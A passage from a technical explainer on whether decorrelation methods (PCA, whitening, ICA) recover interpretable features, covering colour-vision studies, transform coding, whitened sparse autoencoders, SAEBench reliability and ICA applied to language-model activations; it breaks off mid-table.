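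If all the causes were Gaussian, the whitened data would form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and no method could find the rotation. Non-Gaussian causes give the cloud corners or long arms. To see how this helps, take two independent causes with variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis κ. A coordinate at an angle θ between them is s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, and its excess kurtosis is

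κ (cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ)

The coordinate's excess kurtosis equals κ when the coordinate follows one cause and κ/2 at 45 degrees, so ICA can search for the angles where it is furthest from zero. ICA still works if only one cause is Gaussian, because that cause must lie along the one direction left after ICA finds the others.

Rare concepts suit this search well. An on-off concept present in 1% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of 95, and an equal mixture of two such concepts has about half that. For a concept present in 20% of inputs, excess kurtosis is only 0.25, even though its distribution is far from Gaussian. Some versions of ICA therefore use other measures, such as negentropy, which is zero only for a Gaussian.

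### When ICA gives the wrong axes

ICA returns a set of axes whether or not Comon's conditions hold. Simoncelli and Olshausen call its name a bit of a misnomer because the components may not be independent.

#### The causes depend on each other

The concepts A and B in the example have a correlation of 0.375. ICA rotates white data, which keeps the coordinates uncorrelated, so no rotation can return both A and B.

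One common version of ICA finds the rotation with the largest total excess kurtosis. That total is about 2.6 for the sum and difference, rescaled to variance 1, and about 0.8 for the whitened coordinates closest to A and B. This version of ICA would therefore return the same sum and difference as PCA.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that you can't put correlated factors into independent parts of a code, even if you have a label for every factor. It proposes requiring only that the parts be independent when you hold a labelled factor fixed.

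Another option is to stop requiring independence. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model to find parts that it can recombine into valid images. Its score for how well each part of the code matches one factor, where 1 is perfect, was 0.84 with uncorrelated factors and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. The test images were simple artificial scenes, where it is clear what a valid combination looks like.

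#### There are more causes than dimensions

In this case, A has more columns than rows and therefore no inverse. If superposition holds, activations fail Comon's first condition in this way.

#### The mixing isn't linear

If the causes can combine in any way at all, independence no longer identifies them. Locatello and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for methods that learn from unlabelled data. You can see why by building a second set of causes from the first:

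1. Pass each independent cause through a curve that makes it Gaussian with variance 1.
2. Rotate the results by 45 degrees. They stay independent, because they are Gaussian and white.
3. Reverse the curves, so that the new quantities have the same distributions as the old ones.

Each new quantity depends on more than one of the original causes, but the new quantities are as independent as the original causes. A process that starts from the new quantities, reverses these three steps and then mixes the causes as before would produce exactly the same data.

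*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even unlimited data would not help. But the theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that lets some methods find the right answer in practice. The problem may also be less serious for activations than for images. If networks add features together, as the experiment with the elephant and the pink ball suggests, the mixing is at least roughly linear.

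### What ICA found in colour images

ICA has had some success with colour. In *Color opponency is an efficient representation of spectral properties in natural scenes*, Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski (2002) used eight outdoor images from around Bristol that recorded light at 31 wavelengths. They calculated the responses of the eye's three types of cone, took logarithms, and cut the images into patches of seven by seven pixels, each containing 147 numbers.

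ICA described the patches with 147 patterns. Some were edges between light and dark, some were edges between opposing colours, and others were a single colour. One green pattern was active almost all the time, probably because the scenes contained so much vegetation.

| Measure | Cone responses | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mutual information between pairs | 0.152 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Average excess kurtosis | – | 6.6 | 18.6 |
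| Estimated minimum bits at a fixed precision | – | 4.46 | 1.83 |

PCA removed about 92% of the mutual information between pairs, and ICA removed 94%. But ICA's patterns were much sparser and, by this estimate, needed less than half as many bits as PCA's.

PCA and ICA also produced different axes. In an earlier analysis of the same images, *Color Opponency Constitutes A Sparse Representation For the Chromatic Structure*, Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski found that PCA's patterns spread across the whole patch, with colours mostly along the standard blue–yellow and red–green axes. ICA's patterns were confined to small areas, and their colour axes were tilted, with none along the pure red–green axis. The signals on the two standard axes are correlated in natural images, and the researchers suspect that PCA missed the tilted directions because its axes must be perpendicular.

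Lee and colleagues also point out that perpendicular axes inevitably lead to opposing colours. The three cone signals rise and fall together, so the main PCA axis gives all of them positive weights. Any axis perpendicular to it must have both positive and negative weights, which makes it a contrast. The blue–yellow and red–green axes that Ruderman and colleagues found with PCA are therefore weak evidence that the scenes contain opposing colour signals. PCA would also produce contrasts in a neural network from any group of entries that rise and fall together.

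ICA also found opposing colours, which is more informative than the PCA result because ICA doesn't require perpendicular axes. It found them even when the researchers replaced the real cones with imaginary ones whose sensitivities didn't overlap. This change lowered the correlation between the long- and medium-wavelength signals only from 0.99 to 0.94. In natural scenes, light at one wavelength evidently predicts light at others, so the scenes contribute more to the result than the PCA study suggested.

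#### Separating brightness from colour

Each point on the retina has only one cone, so colour and brightness can't be told apart from the signal at a single point. Doi, Inui and colleagues (2003), in *Spatiochromatic Receptive Field Properties Derived from Information-Theoretic Analyses of Cone Mosaic Responses*, modelled this with a patch of 217 cones and about 508,000 samples from 62 photographs. They whitened the responses and then applied ICA, so the effect of the final rotation can be seen separately from the effect of whitening.

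Doi and colleagues used ZCA whitening, and they note that any further rotation would also have left the data white. After whitening, every unit responded to colour, and the units driven mainly by long- or medium-wavelength cones mixed colour with brightness. After the ICA rotation, 94.9% of the units responded to brightness edges and responded little to colour. Another 4.6% responded to yellow–blue or red–green contrasts, and one unit followed the overall level across the patch.

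PCA on the same data gave only two components that distinguished between cone types, and neither separated red from green. Variation shared by all the cones was much larger and masked the differences between them.

This is good evidence that searching for independent components can find a nameable division that decorrelation misses, but weaker evidence that the components are the causes of the scene. An edge in a small patch often comes from the border of an object, but objects hide each other instead of adding together, so images don't fit the linear model exactly.

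The components also depend on how the eye or camera samples the scene. Doi and colleagues report that in earlier studies, which had full colour information at every pixel, only about a third of units responded to brightness alone.

The match with the brain is also partial. *A distributed code for color in natural scenes* (Kellner and Wachtler, 2013) reports that earlier analyses of natural scenes typically found two colour directions, whereas neurons in the visual cortex have more widely distributed preferences.

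### When PCA is the best transform for coding

Even for coding, PCA (the KLT) is only sometimes the best choice. It always gives the smallest squared error if the coder keeps a fixed number of coordinates and drops the rest. For Gaussian signals, it is also the best rotation when the coder keeps every coordinate and rounds it. Akyol and Rose, in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Transform Optimality in Source Coding*, credit Goyal, Zhuang and Vetterli with proving this for any number of bits. Uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates are independent, so coding them separately wastes no bits on shared information.

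*Suboptimality of the Karhunen-Loève transform for transform coding* (Effros, Feng and Zeger, 2004) shows that when a signal's KLT isn't unique, the loss from choosing the worst one can be arbitrarily large. For some signals, even the best KLT is not the best transform.

Akyol and Rose worked out which rotation is best for a coder that rounds finely and uses shorter codes for more common values. The argument has three steps:

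1. The number of bits depends on the sum of the entropies of the separate coordinates, where entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is.
2. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of all the coordinates taken together.
3. The gap between these two figures measures the dependence between the coordinates, so the best rotation is the one that makes this dependence as small as possible.

So the best rotation for this kind of coder is the one ICA is designed to find. Akyol and Rose tested this by mixing four independent causes with a random rotation. The mixture was already uncorrelated, so leaving it unchanged counted as a KLT, but their algorithm found the rotation that separated the causes.

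Concepts A and B are a simple example of the same effect. Coding them separately and exactly takes at least 0.72 bits each, or 1.44 bits per input. Coding their sum and difference, which are the PCA axes, in the same way takes at least 1.16 and 0.92 bits, or 2.08 in total. The PCA axes are therefore worse for a coder that must keep both coordinates, though they are better for one that drops the smaller coordinate.

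The KLT can be optimal even when the coordinates it produces are dependent. Jana and Moulin, in *Optimality of KLT for High-Rate Transform Coding of Gaussian Vector-Scale Mixtures*, prove this for a broad class of non-Gaussian signals in which a random factor multiplies each Gaussian coordinate and the factors can be related. The coordinates may then become large together without being correlated, much as the three colour signals do at the border of an object. No other rotation leaves less total dependence than the KLT does.

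Effros and colleagues show that the KLT can be suboptimal for a coder that must use the same number of bits for every input, even when the KLT's coordinates are fully independent. With such a coder, a transform could separate the causes perfectly and still not be the best one for storing the signal.

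## Does decorrelating activations make the features clearer?

Decorrelation on its own makes features only a little clearer. In image networks, people find principal components easier to interpret than neurons, but in language models this advantage seems limited to the few components with the largest variance. Whitening activations before training an SAE makes individual latents track concepts better, but the SAE reconstructs the activations less accurately. Adding decorrelation to a network's training can sharpen explanations of its decisions, but whitening by itself lowered one network's accuracy by 13 points.

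This is roughly what the theory predicts. Removing correlation does not determine the rotation, so it should work better as preparation for a method that uses additional information than as a way to find features by itself.

### Principal components and neurons in image networks

PCA is one of the oldest tools for looking inside a neural network. Barez and colleagues recount that Elman used it in 1991 to track how the internal state of a simple recurrent network changed as it read a sentence one word at a time.

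Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tested whether PCA could find properties that they had built into 28 artificial filters for striped patterns. The filters differed in the fineness and angle of the stripes they responded to most strongly, and in which side of an edge was dark. PCA on the filters' responses gave axes for fineness and for the dark side but not for angle, while ICA found all three.

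The researchers then studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. They expected its first layer to represent seven properties, based on an earlier study of its neurons. Sixteen principal components covered five of these, and sixteen independent components covered all seven. PCA did not capture the fineness of stripes or the contrast between green and red, and it missed the green–red contrast again in the second layer. Doi and colleagues likewise found that PCA did not separate red from green when applied to the eye's cones.

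PCA probably mixed the green–red contrast with other properties, rather than discarding it for having too little variance. The software that Dey and colleagues used for ICA begins by keeping the same number of leading principal components, so the contrast must have been somewhere in the 16 dimensions that PCA kept. However, the researchers judged which property changed along each axis by looking at generated images, and they warn that people tend to see the changes they expect.

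*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, a later study by the same group (Dey, Taylor and colleagues), compared principal components directly with neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The researchers showed each component or neuron as a row of pictures representing points along its axis, from one end to the other. Twenty-two people saw two versions of each row, one in order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed smoothly. In every layer, they did better on average with principal components than with neurons.

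Two further measurements also favoured PCA:

- In the first fully connected layer, the first 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance. Reaching the same share with neurons takes 2,782 of them.
- In most layers, removing the components with the largest variance damaged the network's accuracy more than removing the neurons with the largest variance.

The variance result is about compactness. PCA by definition captures the most variance possible with a given number of perpendicular axes, so the same number of neurons could not have captured more. The size of the gap shows only that AlexNet's neurons are strongly correlated. The removal result is also expected, because deleting a leading component removes much more of the activation than deleting one neuron does.

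The user study is therefore the best evidence that PCA makes AlexNet easier to interpret, but its test is fairly easy to pass, because a person can put a row of pictures in order without being able to say what the row represents. In the earlier example of two concepts that often occur together, the main PCA axis runs from neither concept, through one of them, to both. Pictures along that axis would change smoothly even though the axis doesn't represent a single concept.

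The neuron axes are also a weak baseline. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that image networks contain directions off the neuron axes that are more interpretable than individual neurons. Some of the advantage of principal components may come simply from being off those axes.

### Principal components in language models

In 2023, researchers compared several sets of directions in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, by how well another model could explain them. GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated a direction and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activation on each token of ten other fragments. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

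In a layer with 2,048 neurons, only about the first 30 principal components tended to score highly. The rest did no better than neurons. Directions from sparse coding, the method behind SAEs, scored higher than principal components, independent components and neurons. The sparse dictionary had 2,048 entries, so its higher scores did not come from having more directions than the layer had dimensions. Its entries could overlap, though, and each had a threshold that set weak activations to zero. Removing the thresholds lowered the scores, but the directions still did better than neurons.

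The same test gave a less clear result in the residual stream, where the sparse directions outperformed the neuron axes only when the researchers scored strongly activating fragments and random fragments separately.

#### PCA on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a much larger comparison on two Gemma-2 models. For each of 500 concepts, they had a language model write texts that express the concept, and paired these with texts that do not. They tested two abilities:

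- **Detection:** does a direction give higher values on texts that contain the concept? The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **Steering:** does adding the direction to the model's activations make it write about the concept? A language model rates the presence of the concept, the relevance of the answer and its fluency from 0 to 2, and a form of average that punishes any low rating combines the three.

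| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages of texts with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent, chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA detected concepts better than chance, which Wu and colleagues call impressive for a method that uses no labels, but it did far worse than subtracting one average from another. It also got considerably worse when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, which is the more realistic case for an auditor.

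This was a narrow test of PCA. Wu and colleagues took the activations for texts that contain a concept, subtracted their average, and kept only the first principal component. If a concept shifts all of those activations by the same amount, subtracting the average removes the shift and leaves only the differences between the texts in other respects.

Including the texts without the concept made no significant difference to the results. To see why, suppose that a concept shifts activations by a distance d along its direction, and that a share p of the texts contain it. The shift then adds a variance of

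p(1 − p)d²

along that direction. With d = 2 and half of the texts containing the concept, this is 1. If the topic of the text varies along another direction with variance 5, the first principal component follows the topic. When only 1% of texts contain the concept, the added variance falls to 0.04. The difference between averages finds the shift in all these cases, provided that the two groups of texts cover similar topics.

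A fairer test of PCA as a basis would use labelled texts to choose the best axis from all the principal components. Choosing SAE features this way raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the published labels caused much of the SAE's poor result. PCA might improve too, but AxBench doesn't include this test. The high score for counting words is another reason for caution, because it means the concepts in these artificial texts often show up in the vocabulary.

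The steering result for SAEs is also disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply that uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma-2-9B, argues that SAEs can outperform the simple baselines, which would leave PCA further behind.

Barez and colleagues give a more general reason to expect little from PCA. PCA describes variance across all the activations, but much of what a researcher wants to find in a network depends on the context or on the region of activation space. Starosolski found a similar problem with colour in images, where the best axes for a whole image did not suit its separate regions. Barez and colleagues recommend PCA mainly as a baseline, although they cite a benchmark in which it sometimes located information better than SAEs.

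### How whitening changes the training of an SAE

Instead of reading features from the decorrelated axes, one might use decorrelation only to prepare the data for an SAE. This was already normal practice in classical sparse coding. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tried it on the activations of two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Their procedure has four steps:

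1. Collect a sample of activations, and compute their mean and covariance matrix.
2. Apply PCA whitening to every activation x, which gives z, and keep this transform fixed from then on.
3. Train the SAE to encode z in a few active latents and to rebuild z from them.
4. Undo the whitening on the rebuilt vector, and measure the rebuilding error against the original activation.

Whitening doesn't let the SAE compute anything new. The encoder starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, and a matrix can absorb any fixed linear transform W:

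W_enc (W x) = (W_enc W) x

An ordinary SAE could therefore learn the same latents, but whitening affects which latents training is likely to reach, because it changes where training starts and how quickly it moves in each direction. It also changes the values that the sparsity penalty sums, since the penalty applies to the code for the whitened activation.

#### The two-dimensional simulation

Sarawatula and Klindt illustrate the benefit with a small simulation. They generated 10,000 points from two sparse causes and mixed them with a random matrix. They then tried every pair of dictionary directions on a grid of 1,024 angles, about a million pairs in all. For each pair, they measured how sparse the resulting code was and how closely the two directions matched the true ones.

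Without whitening, the pairs with the sparsest codes were not the closest to the true directions, so even an SAE that found the sparsest code would have learned the wrong features. After whitening, the sparsest pairs were also the most accurate.

This fits the theory of ICA, in which only a rotation is left to find after whitening. Whitening makes the search much easier because it gives the data the same variance in every direction, so differences in spread can't make one direction look better than another.

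However, the simulation has as many dimensions as causes, so it leaves out superposition. Only experiments with real activations can show whether whitening still helps when features are in superposition.

### Sparse probing, SCR and TPP

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Sarawatula and Klindt used SAEBench, a popular set of indirect tests for SAEs. Three of its scores are meant to measure how well latents match concepts.

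**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it is in French. It picks the k latents most informative about the answer and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those latents alone. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts. With k = 1, a high score means one latent nearly matches the concept.

**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** tests whether deleting latents can remove an unwanted association. Researchers train a probe to recognise a profession, using biased texts in which, for example, all the doctors are men, so the probe may learn to recognise gender instead. They then set the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much the probe improves on balanced texts.

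Suppose the biased probe has 60% accuracy on the balanced texts and a probe trained on balanced texts has 90%. If deleting the gender latents raises the biased probe's accuracy to 69%, the deletion has closed 9 points of the 30-point gap, so the SCR score is 0.3.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** measures whether deleting latents can damage one concept without affecting similar ones. The test trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions, then deletes the N latents that matter most to one probe. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. If the probe for nurses drops 12 percentage points and the others drop 2 on average, the score is 0.10.

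All three are relevant to what an auditor needs. Sparse probing covers both false alarms and missed cases. SCR and TPP come closer to testing whether changing a feature has the intended effect, but they measure that effect on a separately trained probe, not on the language model's own output.

### What whitening gained and what it cost

Sarawatula and Klindt trained 40 SAEs, in pairs that differed only in whether they used whitening. Twelve pairs were ReLU SAEs, which have a sparsity penalty. The other eight were Top-K SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents. Dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 latents, and each SAE saw 500 million tokens. These are the averages, with SCR and TPP measured after deleting 20 latents:

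| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Next-token prediction preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Whitening raised single-latent probing accuracy from 76% to about 81% for both types of SAE. For ReLU SAEs, SCR rose by about half, and TPP became nearly five times as large. For Top-K SAEs, the changes in SCR and TPP were too small to distinguish from chance.

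Despite their large increases, the ReLU SAEs with whitening still scored lower on SCR and TPP than the Top-K SAEs did without it. So whitening may have repaired a weakness of ReLU SAEs that Top-K SAEs don't share. Sarawatula and Klindt similarly suggest that some types of SAE may already get part of the benefit of whitening from their design.

The ReLU comparison is also harder to interpret because whitening changes the scale of the numbers the penalty applies to. Both SAEs in a pair had the same penalty weight, but that weight can produce a different number of active latents after whitening, which could explain some of the gain. In the Top-K pairs, both SAEs had the same target number of active latents, either 80 or 160, so their improvement in sparse probing is better evidence that whitening itself helps.

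But the reconstruction became less accurate. The share of variance that the ReLU SAEs failed to explain rose by about a fifth, from 18.7% to 22.8%, and for Top-K SAEs it rose by about a quarter. Again, coding and readability did not improve together, but this time the features became easier to read while the coding got worse.

### Which of the gains survive an audit of the benchmark

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measures how much SAEBench's scores vary when nothing about the SAE changes. It also tests whether the scores improve as an SAE trains and whether they agree with the ground truth on artificial data.

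#### Random variation

Running the same test on the same SAE with a different random seed gives a slightly different score. Chanin ran each test five times on published SAEs and calculated the standard deviation, s. If you test two SAEs once each, their scores should differ by at least

3.93 × s

before you conclude, with 95% confidence, that one SAE is better. The multiplier is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

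Two of the SAEs that Chanin tested closely match those in half of the whitening experiments. They come from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and have dictionaries of about the same two sizes. The comparison is only approximate, because they are a different type of SAE and the gains below also include Pythia-160M.

| Score | Gain for ReLU SAEs | Gain for Top-K SAEs | Smallest reliable difference between single runs |
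|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent | +0.054 | +0.055 | 0.016 to 0.035 |
| SCR with 20 latents | +0.095 | −0.008 | 0.031 to 0.043 |
| TPP with 20 latents | +0.078 | +0.011 | 0.063 to 0.083 |

Both gains in sparse probing and the ReLU gain in SCR pass their thresholds, and the ReLU gain in TPP is borderline. These thresholds are for single runs, but the gains are averages over 12 or 8 pairs. Averaging over 12 pairs reduces this kind of noise to less than a third of its single-run level, so all three ReLU gains are probably real changes in the scores.

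#### Agreement with the truth

A score can change reliably without measuring how well an SAE recovers the true directions. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Chanin then ranked the SAEs by how closely their dictionaries matched these directions and compared this with their ranking on each test. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and a negative value means better SAEs tend to get worse scores.

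Sparse probing with one latent did reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for questions about one feature and about 0.5 for questions that combined several.

SCR depended heavily on the number of deleted latents. The rank correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents, −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500. The whitening experiments used 20 latents, which is between a setting where SCR was informative (10) and one where it was misleading (50). Even with 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions.

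TPP had a rank correlation of −0.03 with 10 latents, which is no relationship at all, and of 0.46 with 100.

Strangely, both scores also got worse during training in some cases. When Chanin deleted 50 or more latents, TPP got worse for every SAE in the experiment. SCR fell for two of four SAEs even with only 10 deleted. Chanin recommends not using either score.

Only the gain in sparse probing can therefore be taken as evidence of better features. SCR and TPP also rose for ReLU SAEs, but it is unclear what those increases mean. The reported percentages can obscure this, because the largest increase in the study, 372%, is in TPP, the score with the weakest link to the truth.

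#### What sparse probing leaves out

Sparse probing also has gaps, because it measures only when a latent fires and not the direction the latent writes. Chanin shuffled the dictionary directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction. In a version of the test with five latents, the score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857.

An auditor could therefore take the whitening result as evidence that single latents are better detectors, but not as evidence that adding or removing a latent's direction would change the model's behaviour as intended.

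In the same version of the test, an SAE with random weights and a matching number of active latents still scored 0.744, so most of a typical score comes from information that even random latents pick up. Relative to that baseline, an improvement of 0.05 is substantial, although the baseline used a different number of latents from the whitening experiments.

Differences between similar SAEs can also depend on the random seed used in training. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three different seeds each. On sparse probing with one latent, the best variant was different for each seed. The whitening result is more reliable than a single comparison of that kind because it averages over two models, two dictionary sizes and several levels of sparsity. But both models are small by current standards, and Sarawatula and Klindt tested only one middle layer of each.

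### Why whitening can amplify noise

Whitening gives every axis the same variance, including axes along which the activations hardly vary. If one axis carries useful information with variance 4 and another carries only noise with variance 0.01, the noise axis has about 0.25% of their total variance before whitening and half of it afterwards.

Sarawatula and Klindt suspect this is why their whitened SAEs rebuilt activations less accurately. An SAE has a limited number of active latents for each token. If the encoder receives a noise axis at full strength, that axis can activate latents or take up places among the k strongest. Those latents do little to reduce the error, because undoing the whitening makes the noise tiny again.

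A low-variance axis may also carry something important, like the red–green axis in Ruderman and colleagues' forest scenes. Whitening would raise its standard deviation 47-fold relative to the light axis, which would help anyone searching for red fruit. But the covariance matrix doesn't show which low-variance axes are useful and which are noise.

The amplification also depends on estimated variances, and small ones are hard to estimate. Sarawatula and Klindt used 32,768 activations to estimate the covariance matrix for Gemma-2-2B, which is about 14 per dimension. A standard result about random matrices shows how rough such an estimate is. If the true variance were 1 along every axis, and the sample consisted of n independent activations with d dimensions, the estimated variances would range from about

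(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

With d = 2,304 and n = 32,768, the estimated variances would range from 0.54 to 1.60. Dividing by these estimates would leave new activations with variances between about 0.6 and 1.9, so they would not be truly white. The axes with the lowest estimates would be amplified too much. A larger sample would reduce this problem, and collecting activations takes little compute compared with training an SAE on 500 million tokens.

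Whitening can also be made less aggressive. In practice, it divides each axis by √(λ + ε), where λ is the variance along that axis and ε is a small constant. Sarawatula and Klindt include ε only to keep the calculation stable, but a larger value would limit the amplification. With ε = 0.01, for example, no axis could grow more than tenfold. The limit would apply to useful low-variance axes as well as to noise.

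Sarawatula and Klindt also propose combining whitening with a method that removes noise, or training the SAE on how well the language model predicts the next token from the rebuilt activations, instead of on the squared error. Of these ideas, only the last uses information about which small axes matter, because it would measure their effect on the network's predictions.

### Building decorrelation into the network

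PCA and whitened SAEs leave the network unchanged. Another approach is to train the network so that its own axes are less correlated.

Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced concept whitening for image classifiers in 2020. A layer in the network whitens the activations. Whitening leaves their rotation undetermined, so the layer uses labelled images to find a rotation that makes each of several chosen axes respond as strongly as possible to one concept. This gives those axes names from the start, much as the designers of YCbCr chose luma's meaning in advance. But the named axes cover only concepts that someone thought to label, which may not include a hidden fault that an auditor needs to find.

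*SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) uses decorrelation without labelled concepts, and for a different kind of explanation, the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's decision. The usual method is to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps are often noisy, and the researchers argue that correlated features are one cause, because a pixel's influence is spread over many redundant features.

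For each batch of training images, their method:

1. computes the network's features and whitens them in groups of 64;
2. classifies the images from the whitened features;
3. finds the 25% of the input that matters least to the result, and masks it;
4. trains the network to classify correctly, to give similar answers for the masked and original images, and to keep its features uncorrelated.

They use ZCA whitening. Working in groups makes the calculation cheaper, but it leaves any correlation between features in different groups.

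To test the maps, the researchers removed pixels from handwritten digits in the order of importance each map gave them and recorded how accuracy fell. If a map ranks the pixels well, accuracy should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the accuracy curve. The area was 5,353 for ordinary training and 4,459 for an earlier method that uses masking without decorrelation. For SaliencyDecor it was 3,707, which is 17% less than for the earlier method.

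However, the curves compare three different networks as well as the maps, so one network could lose accuracy faster because it is more sensitive to missing pixels. Removing random pixels from each network's input images would show how much of the difference comes from that sensitivity.

SaliencyDecor matched or slightly improved classification accuracy on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the results for one type of network were:

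| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.59% |
| Masking without decorrelation | 92.77% |
| Whitening without masking | 81.40% |
| SaliencyDecor | 95.12% |

Whitening alone therefore lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, while the combination raised it by half a point. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from using the parts together. The strength of the decorrelation term made little difference to accuracy, which was 95.17% with the weakest setting they tried and 95.02% with the strongest. When they extended the method to a vision transformer, they gave the classifier the original features and used the whitened ones only to calculate the decorrelation term.

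The experiment measures whether the explanation points to the right pixels. It does not test whether the decorrelated features are easier to name, so it provides no direct evidence that whitening makes a network's axes readable. Training-time methods are also of limited practical use for auditing, because an auditor usually receives a finished model. Retraining it with decorrelated features would produce a different model, which might not have the same fault.

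## Does rotating towards full independence do better?

Rotating towards full independence has done better on most tests so far. ICA removes correlation as PCA does, then uses non-Gaussianity to choose the rotation, and the resulting axes are usually easier to name. In language models, ICA is also competitive with SAEs at detecting concepts from a few features, and it needs far less data. But the main study of whether people can label ICA's axes had no control group, and ICA can't produce more axes than an activation has dimensions.

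### ICA on word embeddings

A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that appear near it in text. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA to 300-dimensional embeddings and named each axis after the word with the highest value on it. "Ferrari" had high values on the axes for "cars" and "italian", and "Kurosawa" on those for "film" and "japanese".

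The test used to compare methods adds a random intruder to the top five words on each axis. If the five words are "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os", an intruder such as "hamster" should stand out. The score compares the intruder's distance from the five words with their distances from each other, so a score of 1 means the intruder doesn't stand out.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ZCA whitening | 1.04 |
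| PCA whitening | 1.13 |
| Varimax, an older rotation method | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

ZCA, PCA and ICA all gave white data here and differ only in their rotation, so the result is unusually direct evidence that the rotation matters. However, the test was automated, and no person judged the words.

ICA also found similar axes in different languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran it separately on embeddings for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. All seven had axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. PCA's axes matched much less closely across languages.

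They then used the matched axes to translate English words into five other European languages. The first guess was right 19% of the time with ICA and less than 1% of the time with PCA. A method that learned the whole mapping from known translations reached 85%. (ICA also needed known translations, but only to work out which axes correspond.)

Mixing each language's embeddings with a different random linear transform barely changed ICA's accuracy. Whitening undoes any such transform except for a rotation, which ICA then finds. The agreement between languages therefore suggests that the axes reflect patterns in word meaning rather than the original coordinates of each set of embeddings.

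### The first ICA baseline for language models

Activations are harder to analyse than word embeddings because they also depend on the surrounding text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. They scored 150 features per method with the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 test described earlier.

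SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. ICA, the best of those alternatives, scored about as well as the SAE in layer 4, and the SAE had little advantage in the final layer.

The ICA baseline used about 4 million activations, fewer than the SAEs, because ICA was slow to converge. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that this baseline underestimated ICA because it used a standard version of FastICA, the usual ICA algorithm, which they found unreliable on language-model activations. Activation vectors that are much longer than others can distort the fit. A few axes may also keep turning back and forth, which is enough to make the whole fit fail under the standard convergence rule.

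### How ICA Lens works

Liu and Han applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Their procedure for each layer is:

1. Collect the activations at one million randomly chosen tokens.
2. Divide each activation by its length, which they call row normalization.
3. Subtract the mean and whiten the result.
4. Use FastICA to rotate the axes until they stop moving.
5. If too many axes are still moving, halve the number of axes and start again.

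Dividing by length stops a few very long activations from dominating the fit. It also discards any information that the length carries.

#### The FastICA objective

FastICA measures non-Gaussianity with the function log cosh, the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine. If a coordinate y has mean zero and variance 1 and follows a Gaussian distribution, the average of log cosh y is about 0.375. FastICA looks for perpendicular axes whose averages are as far from this value as possible, so in the usual formulation it maximises

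Σ (average of log cosh yⱼ − 0.375)²

where j runs over the axes. For an on-off concept present in 1% of inputs, the average is about 0.10, so an axis that follows this concept contributes a lot to the sum.

Excess kurtosis would also detect such a concept, but it depends heavily on extreme values. A token ten standard deviations from the mean contributes 10,000 to the sum of fourth powers but only 9.3 to the sum of log cosh values. Log cosh is therefore safer for activations, which contain many outliers.

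#### The relaxed convergence rule

After each step, FastICA measures how far every axis has turned. The standard rule accepts a layer only if the change is below 0.0001 for all of them. If a layer fails, Liu and Han accept it anyway when at least 95% of its axes pass, and they flag the others as unstable. With one million activations, the number of GPT-2's 12 layers that passed was:

| Activations | All axes must settle | 95% of axes is enough |
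|---|---|---|
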